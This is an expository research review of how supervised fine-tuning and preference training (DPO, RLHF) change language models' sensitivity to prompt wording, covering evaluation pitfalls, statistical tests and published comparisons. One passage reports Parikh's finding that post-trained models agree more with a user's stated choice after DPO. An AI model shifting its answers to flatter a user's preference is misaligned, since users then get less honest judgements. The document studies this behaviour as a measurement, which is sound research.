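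Munjal and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes models more dependent on examples, but they tested the base and tuned models under different conditions. Each of a base model's 20 attempts began with a different token, while the tuned models sampled at a temperature of 0.05, so their 20 attempts must have been nearly identical. The tuned models also had to write their answers in JSON, while a small language model extracted the base models' answers from ordinary text. Kimi K2 failed a third of these school problems without examples but solved 96% with them, so the mathematics probably wasn't too hard for it. The examples may only have shown it how to present an answer that the scoring program could read.

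The scoring method also changed other gaps in the same study. On MATH-500, the base version of Qwen3 14B led its tuned version by 10.8 points under one automatic grader and by 0.8 points under another.

A fair comparison needs results with and without examples, using the same sampling and scoring for both models. The examples must also stay the same across prompt variants. If they all use the phrasing of one variant, a base model may do better on that variant because it continues a familiar pattern. Base models also pick up layout from examples, so *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses two versions of its three examples for base models, one with lists and Markdown emphasis and one with the same content but without that formatting.

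### Invalid answers

If a base model puts only 2% of its probability on the listed options, its forced-choice answer may change between wordings for reasons that have little to do with the question.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, excluded a condition from statistical comparisons if the permitted answers together received less than 30% of a model's probability. Testers who use such a cut-off should fix it in advance and apply it to both models. They should also report the results without it, because removing questions that the base model failed to answer may leave an unusually easy set.

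Valid answers don't guarantee that the scoring method is neutral. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Jaekeol Choi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to judge whether products matched a search query. The model was already instruction-tuned, so it was not a base model. Choi measured how much the model's accuracy varied across ten wordings of the instructions, using the standard deviation, before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning separately on each of two wordings.

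| Scoring | Before | After, first training wording | After, second training wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | 1.21 points | 1.41 points | 1.71 points |
| Forced choice | 1.36 points | 1.19 points | 1.38 points |

Fine-tuning seems to have made the model more sensitive to wording when measured by written answers but not by forced choice, even though 99.8% of the written answers were valid. The differences are half a point or less, so either pattern could easily be noise. This disagreement is another reason to report both scores.

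### Higher accuracy

A model that knows more answers will usually flip less. Suppose a base model and its tuned version both flip on 5% of the questions they know and 40% of those they don't. If the base model knows half of the answers and the tuned model knows 80%, the base model flips on 22.5% of all questions and the tuned model on 12%. The tuned model looks almost twice as consistent even though it reacts to wording in the same way.

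One remedy is to compare the models only on questions that both answer correctly. Testers should select these questions using one wording and leave that wording out of the consistency test. Otherwise, one of the answers being compared is guaranteed to be correct. Another remedy is to find a base model of a different size with about the same accuracy as the preference-trained model, though size may also affect consistency.

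*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that tuned models gave less varied answers to the same prompt than their base model, partly because they made fewer mistakes. When the researchers looked only at correct answers, 83% of the loss of variety remained on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a coding test. The share of the difference that accuracy explains therefore depends on the task.

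The unmatched result still belongs in the report, because users benefit from a more consistent model even if tuning improves consistency by improving accuracy.

### Lower entropy

Tuned models often concentrate their probability on fewer answers, which reduces random disagreement between runs. Using the same temperature for both models doesn't correct for this. Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of 0.6, even though the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model.

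For one-token answers, testers can raise the tuned model's temperature until its average entropy matches the base model's. A temperature of $T$ divides all log-odds by $T$, so a temperature of 3 would undo the tripling in the earlier example. If the difference between the models then disappears, sharpening probably explains it.

Testers should choose a single temperature for the whole test, using a separate set of questions that each appear in only one wording. Choosing a temperature for each question could hide a change caused by a wording-dependent reward. In the case where the tuned model ended at 0.90 and 0.10, for example, a temperature of 11 would restore the original 0.55 and 0.45.

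Raising the temperature can ruin longer answers. Slocum and colleagues show a story, written by a DPO model at a temperature of 1.4, that breaks down into fragments of code and stray words. *The Price of Format* (2025) also finds that a full chat template limits how much variety a higher temperature restores. For long answers, it is better to run each prompt repeatedly and subtract how much each model's answers to the same prompt differ, although heavy noise can hide an effect of wording.

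### Several training stages between the two models

Some developers release a checkpoint after each stage of training, which allows narrower comparisons than base against final. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public series for several sizes of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, for Tülu 3 8B and for Zephyr 7B. Most of them allow these comparisons:

| Checkpoints compared | What changed between them |
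|---|---|
| Base and SFT | Training on example answers, usually in chat format |
| SFT and DPO | Training on preference pairs |
| DPO and final | Reinforcement learning, mainly on checkable tasks |
| Base and final | All of the above |

The second row comes closest to isolating preference training, which may explain little of even a large difference between the base and final models. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), OLMo 2 7B failed 194 of 400 recall tests as a base model, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 at the end of training. SFT accounts for 136 of the 146 failures that disappeared.

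Other changes do appear at the DPO stage. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked models about personal choices, such as whether Luna was the better name for a cat. Adding "I've settled on Luna" raised agreement by 19 points in OLMo 3.1 32B before DPO and by 42 points after it. Comparing only the base and final models could not have shown which stage caused the increase.

The same training method can also have different effects depending on what came before. Karouzos and colleagues followed two versions of OLMo 3 7B, one built for long reasoning ("Think") and one for direct answers ("Instruct"). Both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Relative to the base model, Think lost 62% of the variety in its answers at SFT and 4% at DPO, while Instruct lost 38% and 23%. SFT had left little variety in Think for DPO to remove. The developers also started Instruct's SFT from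 Think's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. Testers should check where each stage started before they attribute a difference to it.

Even neighbouring checkpoints differ in training data as well as method. A stronger design is to train several models from one SFT checkpoint. One could be trained with DPO, another with DPO on reversed preferences, and a third with further SFT on the preferred answers alone. If consistency changed only in the first two, and in opposite directions, the preferences would be the likely cause. Training each model with several random seeds would show how much the results vary between runs.

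Laubrock used a design of this kind to study supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training five versions of OLMo 2 7B on the same 20,000 conversations. Four of the versions also received about 2,000 extra judgments of news articles. In one version these judgments correctly labelled the articles as human or AI writing, in another the labels followed a stereotype, in a third they were random, and in the fourth the judgments were about an unrelated question. Each version was trained with three random seeds. Because the rest of the training was identical, differences between the versions can be attributed to the added examples.

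### When the comparison itself depends on wording

Laubrock's main experiment shows that a carefully designed comparison of base and tuned models can still depend on how the question is phrased. Six base models and their tuned versions classified German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries as written by a person or an AI, which gives 18 combinations of model pair and text type. Both versions of each model received identical plain prompts, and the study averaged over both orders of the answer options.

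The score, $d'$, measures how well a model's preference for answering "AI" separates AI texts from human ones. Zero means no separation, and a negative score means the model's preference for answering "AI" tends to be stronger for human texts than for AI texts. The tuned model scored lower than its base model in 14 of the 18 combinations.

Laubrock then repeated the test with a paraphrased prompt and with one that put the question before the text. Across all three prompts, the score fell in 39 of 54 comparisons, by 0.29 on average. But only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type showed a decrease under every prompt, and only 5 of those had decreases that were statistically clear each time. If each comparison had an independent 72% chance of showing a decrease (39 out of 54), about 7 combinations would show one under all three prompts. The direction of the change for a given model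 and text type was therefore not very dependable, though the sizes of the changes under the original and paraphrased prompts were strongly correlated (0.81).

Putting the question first reversed the average result for two of the six models. It also changed the estimated effect of tuning by 0.30 for a typical combination, when the effect itself was only about 0.43 in either direction.

The chat template could matter just as much. On textbook summaries, the base version of OLMo 3 scored 0.01. The Think version scored 0.39 with the plain prompt and −0.32 with the chat template, so tuning seemed to help in one format and hurt in the other. The plain-prompt result is doubtful, because the two permitted answers together had only about 30% of the model's probability.

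These scores measure how well models judge texts, not how consistently they answer. But a consistency test has the same weakness, because another set of variants might favour the other model. Testers can check for this by splitting their variants into two groups and comparing the models on each. Laubrock's stage-by-stage results also show that, in most cases, the drop in score had already happened after SFT, so preference training may not have caused it.

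### A paired test

Because both models answer the same questions, McNemar's test can compare them as it compares two wordings. Suppose 500 questions produce the following results, where "inconsistent" means a model's answers to the variants did not all agree.

| | Base consistent | Base inconsistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned consistent | 375 | 25 | 400 |
| Tuned inconsistent | 50 | 50 | 100 |
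| Total | 425 | 75 | 500 |

The tuned model is inconsistent on 20% of questions and the base model on 15%, a difference of 5 percentage points. Only the 75 questions on which the models differ determine that result. With $b=50$, $c=25$ and $n=500$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{\sqrt{73.75}}{500}\approx0.017$$

The 95% interval is about 1.6 to 8.4 points. McNemar's statistic is $25^2/75=8.33$, above the cut-off of 3.84, and the p-value is about 0.004.

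Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would give a standard error of 0.024 and an interval of about 0.3 to 9.7 points, so the difference would only just be significant. Pairing helps because both models are inconsistent on the same 50 questions, when only 15 would be expected if their inconsistencies were unrelated.

For measures such as pairwise agreement or the standard deviation of accuracy, a bootstrap over questions also works, as long as each resampled question keeps both models' answers. Jaekeol Choi used this paired method on a test of ranking search results. Neither of two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 8B differed clearly from the original model in sensitivity to wording, but the two versions differed clearly from each other. Testing each model separately and comparing which results were significant would have missed the difference between the two versions.

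Asking more questions makes the comparison of two models more precise, but it can't show whether preference training has the same effect on other models. That requires several pairs of models, with each model family counted once. Laubrock averaged the results within each of six families and tested the six averages. With the original prompt, the mean change was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). With the question placed first, the mean change was similar, at −0.30, but the families varied so much that it was no longer statistically significant.

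## What comparisons of base and preference-trained models have found

Some published comparisons find tuned models less sensitive to wording than their base models, and others find them more sensitive. The studies changed prompts in different ways and used different measures. Most compared released models that had both SFT and preference training, so they can't show which caused a difference.

### Survey questions and typos

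Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, gave nine models survey questions from the Pew Research Center. Six were the base and chat versions of Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The chat versions were trained with SFT and RLHF. The other three were two GPT-3.5 models and Solar, a version of the 70B Llama 2 base model with instruction tuning but no RLHF.

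The test had 2,578 pairs of questions. In 739 pairs, the second version made a change known to shift people's answers, such as starting with "Wouldn't you agree", reversing the options or removing the middle option from a scale. In the other 1,839, the second version had typos or scrambled letters inside words, which don't normally change people's answers.

Each model answered every version 50 times at temperature 1. Tjuatja and colleagues counted how many answers moved towards or away from particular options, then averaged the counts across all questions of each type.

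The base models usually shifted their answers more than the chat models did when the wording was biased, especially when a question invited agreement or asked about forbidding something. But when the middle option was removed, most RLHF-trained models shifted more than the base models. Typos also tended to shift the chat models more. In the 29 combinations of model size, question type and typo where both the base and the chat model shifted significantly, the chat model shifted more in 23, and its shift was 81% larger on average.

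These two results don't conflict, because ignoring a hint about the desired answer, such as "Wouldn't you agree", is different from recognizing a misspelled question. The typo comparison leaves out 16 of the 45 possible combinations, those in which only one model or neither shifted significantly.

The measure does not detect shifts that cancel out. The larger shifts therefore show that typos pushed the chat models towards particular options, but not that typos changed more answers in total.

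Tjuatja and colleagues saw no clear effect of instruction tuning alone, which might suggest that RLHF caused the differences. But the evidence comes from one model, Solar, whose tuning data differed from that of the Llama 2 chat models.

### Questions about values

Moore and colleagues built ValueConsistency, a set of about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, counting paraphrases and translations. GPT-4 generated the questions, and the researchers reviewed them. The researchers compared tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi families with their base versions. They describe the tuned models as "alignment fine-tuned" but could not examine the tuned models' training data.

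One study used forced-choice questions and measured inconsistency as the distance of each prompt's option probabilities from the centroid across prompts, on a scale with a maximum of about 0.46 for two options. Across different questions on the same topic, inconsistency averaged 0.12 for the 70B Llama 3 base model and 0.19 for its chat version. The people surveyed in the study averaged 0.29.

However, questions on the same topic are not equivalent prompts. Someone can find euthanasia morally acceptable and still oppose legalizing it, so the chat model's higher score may reflect distinctions that a thoughtful person would also make.

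Paraphrases are a better test, and base models were usually more consistent on those too. Llama 3 seems to be an exception. A chart caption in the paper lists it as one, but the main text says its chat version was 33% less consistent than the base model. The same sentence contrasts it with "all other chat models", which were more inconsistent than their base models. That contrast only makes sense if the Llama 3 chat model was less *in*consistent, so the caption is probably right.

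Sharpening is another possible explanation for the averages. It brings agreeing answers closer together and drives disagreeing ones further apart, which would widen the range of scores across topics. The Llama 3 scores are consistent with this, since the base model scored between 0.07 and 0.20 on every topic, while the chat model ranged from 0 to 0.45.

### Paraphrases and templates under POSIX

Chatterjee and colleagues compared four base models with their chat or instruct versions using POSIX, which measures how much a response's probability changes when the prompt is reworded. They describe the tuned models as having been trained with both instruction tuning and human preferences.

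Each test set contained the original prompt and 20 variants of one kind. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the paraphrases, and the templates used layouts like those in FormatSpread. The open-ended requests came from Alpaca, a set of instructions for training assistants, and the multiple-choice questions came from MMLU. Each cell below gives the base model's score followed by the tuned model's.

| Model pair | Open-ended, paraphrases | Open-ended, templates | Multiple-choice, paraphrases | Multiple-choice, templates |
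|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.252 → 0.660 | 0.202 → 0.164 | 0.160 → 0.135 | 1.120 → 0.809 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.249 → 0.413 | 0.150 → 0.150 | 0.110 → 0.134 | 1.106 → 1.048 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.242 → 0.296 | 0.217 → 0.124 | 0.108 → 0.126 | 1.222 → 1.464 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.281 → 0.633 | 0.369 → 0.192 | 0.189 → 0.831 | 1.672 → 1.499 |

All four tuned models scored as more sensitive than their base models to paraphrases of open-ended requests and to spelling errors in those requests. When the template changed, three of the four tuned models scored as less sensitive than their base models on each type of question.

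For Llama 2, the average rose from 0.252 to 0.660, so changing the wording typically altered the probability of a response by a factor of 1.9 per token, up from 1.3. With 5,000 open-ended requests, the standard error of each average is at most about 0.005, so chance can't explain the increases.

Adding a worked example to the prompt can change whether the base or the chat model scores higher. On multiple-choice paraphrases without an example, Llama 2 base scored slightly higher than the chat model (0.160 against 0.135). With one example, the base model's score fell to 0.035 and the chat model's to 0.064.

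### Could lower entropy explain the higher scores?

The lower entropy of tuned models can by itself change a POSIX score. The next table uses the earlier simplified case, in which tuning only triples the log-odds of answer A over answer B. In the first column of results, the probability of A is 0.55 under one wording and 0.45 under the other, so the most probable answer differs. In the second column, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.85, so the most probable answer is the same.

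| Measure | Different answers, before → after | Same answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| POSIX | 0.20 → 0.60 | 0.11 → 0.005 |
| Distance from the centroid, as in Moore and colleagues | 0.035 → 0.105 | 0.06 → 0.02 |
| Expected change in 50 answers, as in Tjuatja and colleagues | 5 → 15 | 5 → 0.3 |

Sharpening raises all three measures when the wordings lead to different answers and lowers them when the answers agree. Two paraphrases of an open-ended request usually produce responses that differ by at least a few words. In the simplified case, multiplying the log-odds by 2.6 would raise POSIX from 0.252 to 0.660. Lower entropy could therefore produce Llama 2's entire increase, even if the chat model's ability to interpret the paraphrases matched the base model's.

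Sharpening probably doesn't explain the template results. A multiple-choice template score above 1 means that changing the template typically altered a response's probability by a factor of about three per token, so the models were probably writing different text under different templates. If so, sharpening should have raised the scores, but three of the four fell. The tuned models may have been better at recognizing a multiple-choice question in an unfamiliar layout.

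Style could also contribute to the higher scores. A chat model that begins by restating the request will use different words for each paraphrase, which raises POSIX even if the rest of the answer stays the same. Comparing the meanings of the responses would help show how much real inconsistency remains.

### A measure that sharpening does not change

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 50 open models. Its measure, Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS), starts with the log-odds of the correct answer:

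$$v(x)=\log\frac{p(y^*\mid x)}{1-p(y^*\mid x)}$$

where $y^*$ is the correct answer. The researchers masked different combinations of words in the question and options, and recalculated $v$ each time. For two words, the interaction is

$$I=v(\text{both})-v(\text{first only})-v(\text{second only})+v(\text{neither})$$

This is the effect of both words together beyond what each contributes alone. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" mean "beginner" only as a pair. Larger groups of words have a similar formula.

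The researchers then rescaled the interactions for each prompt to lie between −1 and 1 and ignored the smallest ones. IPS compares the same interaction under two templates, $T_1$ and $T_2$:

$$\mathrm{IPS}=\text{average of }\ \frac{|\tilde I(T_1)-\tilde I(T_2)|}{\tfrac12\big(|\tilde I(T_1)|+|\tilde I(T_2)|\big)}$$

where $\tilde I$ is a rescaled interaction. The ratio is 0 if the interaction doesn't change, 1 if it triples and 2 if it changes sign. The 50 models averaged between 1.27 and 1.75, so the interactions changed a great deal even in the most stable model.

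Almost all instruct and chat models had lower IPS than their base models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC and MMLU, where the templates differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. The tuned models also scored as less sensitive in a test that used paraphrases and reordered instructions on Dolly-15k, a set of mostly open-ended requests. Most of the improvement came from interactions between small groups of words, while interactions among many words remained almost as unstable as before.

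Tripling all the log-odds would triple every interaction, but the rescaling would cancel the change, so this simple kind of sharpening can't explain the lower scores. Higher accuracy might, since IPS is based on the probability of the correct answer.

The result applies to supervised fine-tuning and preference training together. The researchers attribute the improvement to supervised fine-tuning, but they compared released instruct and chat models from families such as Llama and OLMo, whose developers also use preference training.

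### What supervised fine-tuning does by itself

Studies that use only SFT also find changes in both directions. *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (Fierro, Li and Søgaard, 2024) compared the original LLaMA 7B with ten versions, each fine-tuned on a different set of instructions.

| Test | Base model | Ten SFT models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 31.1% | 33.6% to 45.3% |
| Spread of MMLU accuracy over three instructions | 1.6 points | 0.2 to 1.1 points |
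| Same answer to paraphrased statements of fact | 81.9% | 80.5% to 84.8% |

All ten SFT models had a smaller spread of accuracy than the base model. The improvement on factual paraphrases, such as "X was born in Y" and "X is originally from Y", was less reliable. The base model's score on these varied by 1.4 points between contexts, and only six of the ten SFT models improved by more than that. Fierro and colleagues also chose different prompts to suit the base and tuned models, which may account for part of the gain.

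SFT can also increase sensitivity. In July 2025, several of the researchers who developed POSIX used it to study the training loss for SFT. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, started with five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three instruction datasets. Ordinary SFT trains a model to predict the response but not the prompt. They gave each part its own weight:

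$$\mathcal L=-\frac{1}{N}\Big[\lambda_p\sum_{\text{prompt}}\log P(\text{token})+\lambda_r\sum_{\text{response}}\log P(\text{token})\Big]$$

Here $\lambda_p$ is the weight on prompt tokens, $\lambda_r$ is the weight on response tokens, and $N$ is the number of tokens with a weight above zero. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. Ordinary SFT uses $\lambda_p=0$ and $\lambda_r=1$. Trying 35 combinations of weights for every model and dataset required 525 training runs.

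Ordinary SFT often made models more sensitive than their base versions. For Llama 3 8B, this happened with all three datasets. So SFT without any preference training can produce the same kind of increase that POSIX shows in released chat models.

The test prompts came from Alpaca, which was also one of the training datasets and part of another. Some models may therefore have trained on the original wording of a test prompt but not on its paraphrases. This overlap can't explain the whole result, because Llama 3 8B also became more sensitive after training on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples drawn from other sources.

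Ordinary SFT gave the lowest sensitivity in only one of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. This isn't strong evidence against it, because if all 35 weightings were equally good, each would come first in about 0.43 combinations on average. A more informative result is that lower response weights consistently reduced sensitivity.

In the same study, ordinary SFT left the probability of the reference responses in one training dataset about the same for most models, while the probability of the prompts fell. This doesn't rule out sharpening as the cause of the higher POSIX scores, since POSIX uses the models' own responses.

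### Further fine-tuning on one task

The August 2026 study by Jaekeol Choi measured sensitivity before and after SFT on a single task, judging whether a passage answers a search query. Its Qwen3 models were already instruction-tuned, so the study shows the effect of additional SFT, not of turning a base model into an assistant.

Choi fine-tuned each model with one fixed instruction, then tested it with ten others. The score was nDCG@10, which measures how well the ten highest-ranked passages are ordered and has a maximum of 1. Sensitivity was the standard deviation of this score across the ten test instructions.

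| Model | Before | After training with a short instruction | After training with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

SFT reduced sensitivity by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. At 8B, neither the decrease nor the increase was statistically clear.

The scores for individual instructions help explain the difference. Before SFT, the 1.7B model scored 0.20 with the instruction "Does the passage answer the query?" and 0.48 with its best instruction. After SFT with the short instruction, those scores rose to 0.48 and 0.54. Training mostly improved the small model's performance on instructions it had handled badly. The 8B model had little to correct because it scored at least 0.69 with every instruction before SFT.

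Model size doesn't fully predict how much preference training reduces sensitivity. Mistral 7B started at 0.0174, higher than Qwen3 8B, but training lowered its sensitivity only to 0.0165 or 0.0155. The scoring method can also matter, as it did in Choi's separate test with product searches.

### Separating preference training from SFT

Few studies isolate the effect of DPO or RLHF on prompt sensitivity. None of the comparisons above tests a model on the same neutral rewordings immediately before and after preference training. The 2025 loss study ran DPO on all 525 fine-tuned models, using about 60,000 preference pairs, but reported POSIX only for the models before DPO.

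The original POSIX study offers an indirect comparison. Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B base models on FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions, with no preference training. On paraphrased open-ended requests, the results were:

| Model | Base | SFT on FLAN | Released chat or instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.252 | 0.267 | 0.660 |
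| Mistral 7B | 0.242 | 0.278 | 0.296 |

FLAN training barely changed Llama 2's score, but the chat model's score was more than twice as high. The increase may have come from RLHF, Meta's own SFT data, or both. The SFT data differ from FLAN and could have taught the model a more conversational style. Chatterjee and colleagues write that the released models were less sensitive than the FLAN models in most cases, except when the template changed on MMLU. The open-ended paraphrases are also an exception for both models.

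Parikh compared checkpoints from four open training series, using questions about personal choices. One version of a question ended "Luna is the better choice, right?" and another replaced "right?" with "maybe?". No base model's answers clearly differed between the two versions. The final models in all four series agreed with the "maybe?" version more often, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Some difference is reasonable, since it is easier to agree that something may be the better choice than that it is. The prompt format may also have contributed, because the base models received plain text and the final models received a chat prompt.

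Parikh also found that "right?" raised agreement, compared with a neutral question, by 9 points in the base model of OLMo 3.1 32B and by 16 points after DPO. These tests concern cues about what the user wants, so they don't show whether DPO makes a model more sensitive to neutral paraphrases.

Other comparisons of training stages suggest that the effect of DPO depends heavily on the preference data. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how features of a supplied text, such as its word overlap with the question, affect a model's use of that text. SFT produced the same sensitivities in all four models. DPO then largely removed them in one model, but it strengthened the sensitivity to word overlap in Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on different preference data. DPO tended to strengthen sensitivity to a feature when the preferred responses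 had more of it than the rejected ones, and to weaken it when they had less.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found a similar contrast between two OLMo models. A bias towards harmless options appeared mainly at the DPO stage of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, but at no stage of OLMo 3 32B Think, which also went through DPO. The preference pairs for Instruct ranked chat responses, while those for Think contrasted the outputs of a strong and a weak reasoning model. If prompt sensitivity behaves the same way, DPO may increase it with one dataset and reduce it with another.

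A suitable design for testing this already exists. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trains models along five paths:

1. SFT only
2. SFT, then DPO
3. SFT, then GRPO, a reinforcement learning method
4. SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
5. SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

The study measures value preferences, but testing the same checkpoints on equivalent prompts would show what DPO adds after SFT and whether the order of the later stages matters.

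### Why the comparisons disagree

The last column of this table gives the tuned model's sensitivity relative to the model it came from. "Both" means SFT and preference training.

| Model pair | Training difference | Change to the prompt | Measure | Sensitivity after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, three sizes (Tjuatja and colleagues) | Both | Biased survey wording | Average shift in answers | Mostly lower |
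| Llama 2, three sizes (Tjuatja and colleagues) | Both | Typos | Average shift in answers | Mostly higher |
| Llama 3 70B (Moore and colleagues) | Both | Different questions on one topic | Distance between probabilities | Higher |
| Llama 3 70B (Moore and colleagues) | Both | Paraphrases | Distance between probabilities | Probably lower |
| Llama 2 and Yi (Moore and colleagues) | "Alignment fine-tuning" | Paraphrases | Distance between probabilities | Higher |
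| Four 7B and 8B pairs (Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) | Both | Paraphrased open-ended requests | POSIX | Higher in all four |
| Four 7B and 8B pairs (Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) | Both | Multiple-choice templates | POSIX | Lower in three |
| Pairs among 50 open models (*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity*) | SFT, often with preference training | Small format changes and paraphrases | IPS | Lower in almost all |
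| LLaMA 7B and ten tuned versions (Fierro and colleagues) | SFT | Reworded instructions on MMLU | Spread of accuracy | Lower in all ten |
| Five base models and their SFT versions (Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) | SFT | Paraphrases, typos and templates | POSIX | Often higher |
| Qwen3 1.7B and 4B (Jaekeol Choi) | Extra SFT on one task | Reworded instructions | Variation in ranking score | 54% to 71% lower |
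| Qwen3 8B (Jaekeol Choi) | Extra SFT on one task | Reworded instructions | Variation in ranking score | No clear change |

Every "higher" result in the table comes from a measure that sharpening can raise. Multiplying all the log-odds by the same amount does not change IPS, forced-choice accuracy, forced-choice flip rates or Choi's ranking of passages. On these measures, tuning lowered sensitivity or had no clear effect. Ok and colleagues, for example, usually found lower flip rates in tuned models.

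Differences in task type can't explain all of this disagreement, even though most POSIX increases came from open-ended requests and the other measures were mostly used on tasks with fixed answers. Both POSIX and IPS studies tested paraphrased open-ended requests, with opposite results. They used different requests and models, so the comparison is imperfect, but it makes the choice of measure a likely cause.

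Higher accuracy probably contributes to the "lower" results. The tuned models studied by Fierro and colleagues and by Choi performed better on average, and much of the reduction Choi found came from correcting failures on particular instructions. A smaller spread of accuracy doesn't prove that individual answers changed less often.

The effect of tuning also depends on the kind of edit. With the same measure and models, tuning mostly reduced sensitivity to template changes but increased sensitivity to paraphrases of open-ended requests. SFT gives a model practice at recognizing and answering questions in a set format, which should help it ignore separators and layout, but it doesn't necessarily teach the model to write the same response to two differently worded requests.

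Preference training isn't needed to explain either direction, since SFT alone produced both increases and decreases.
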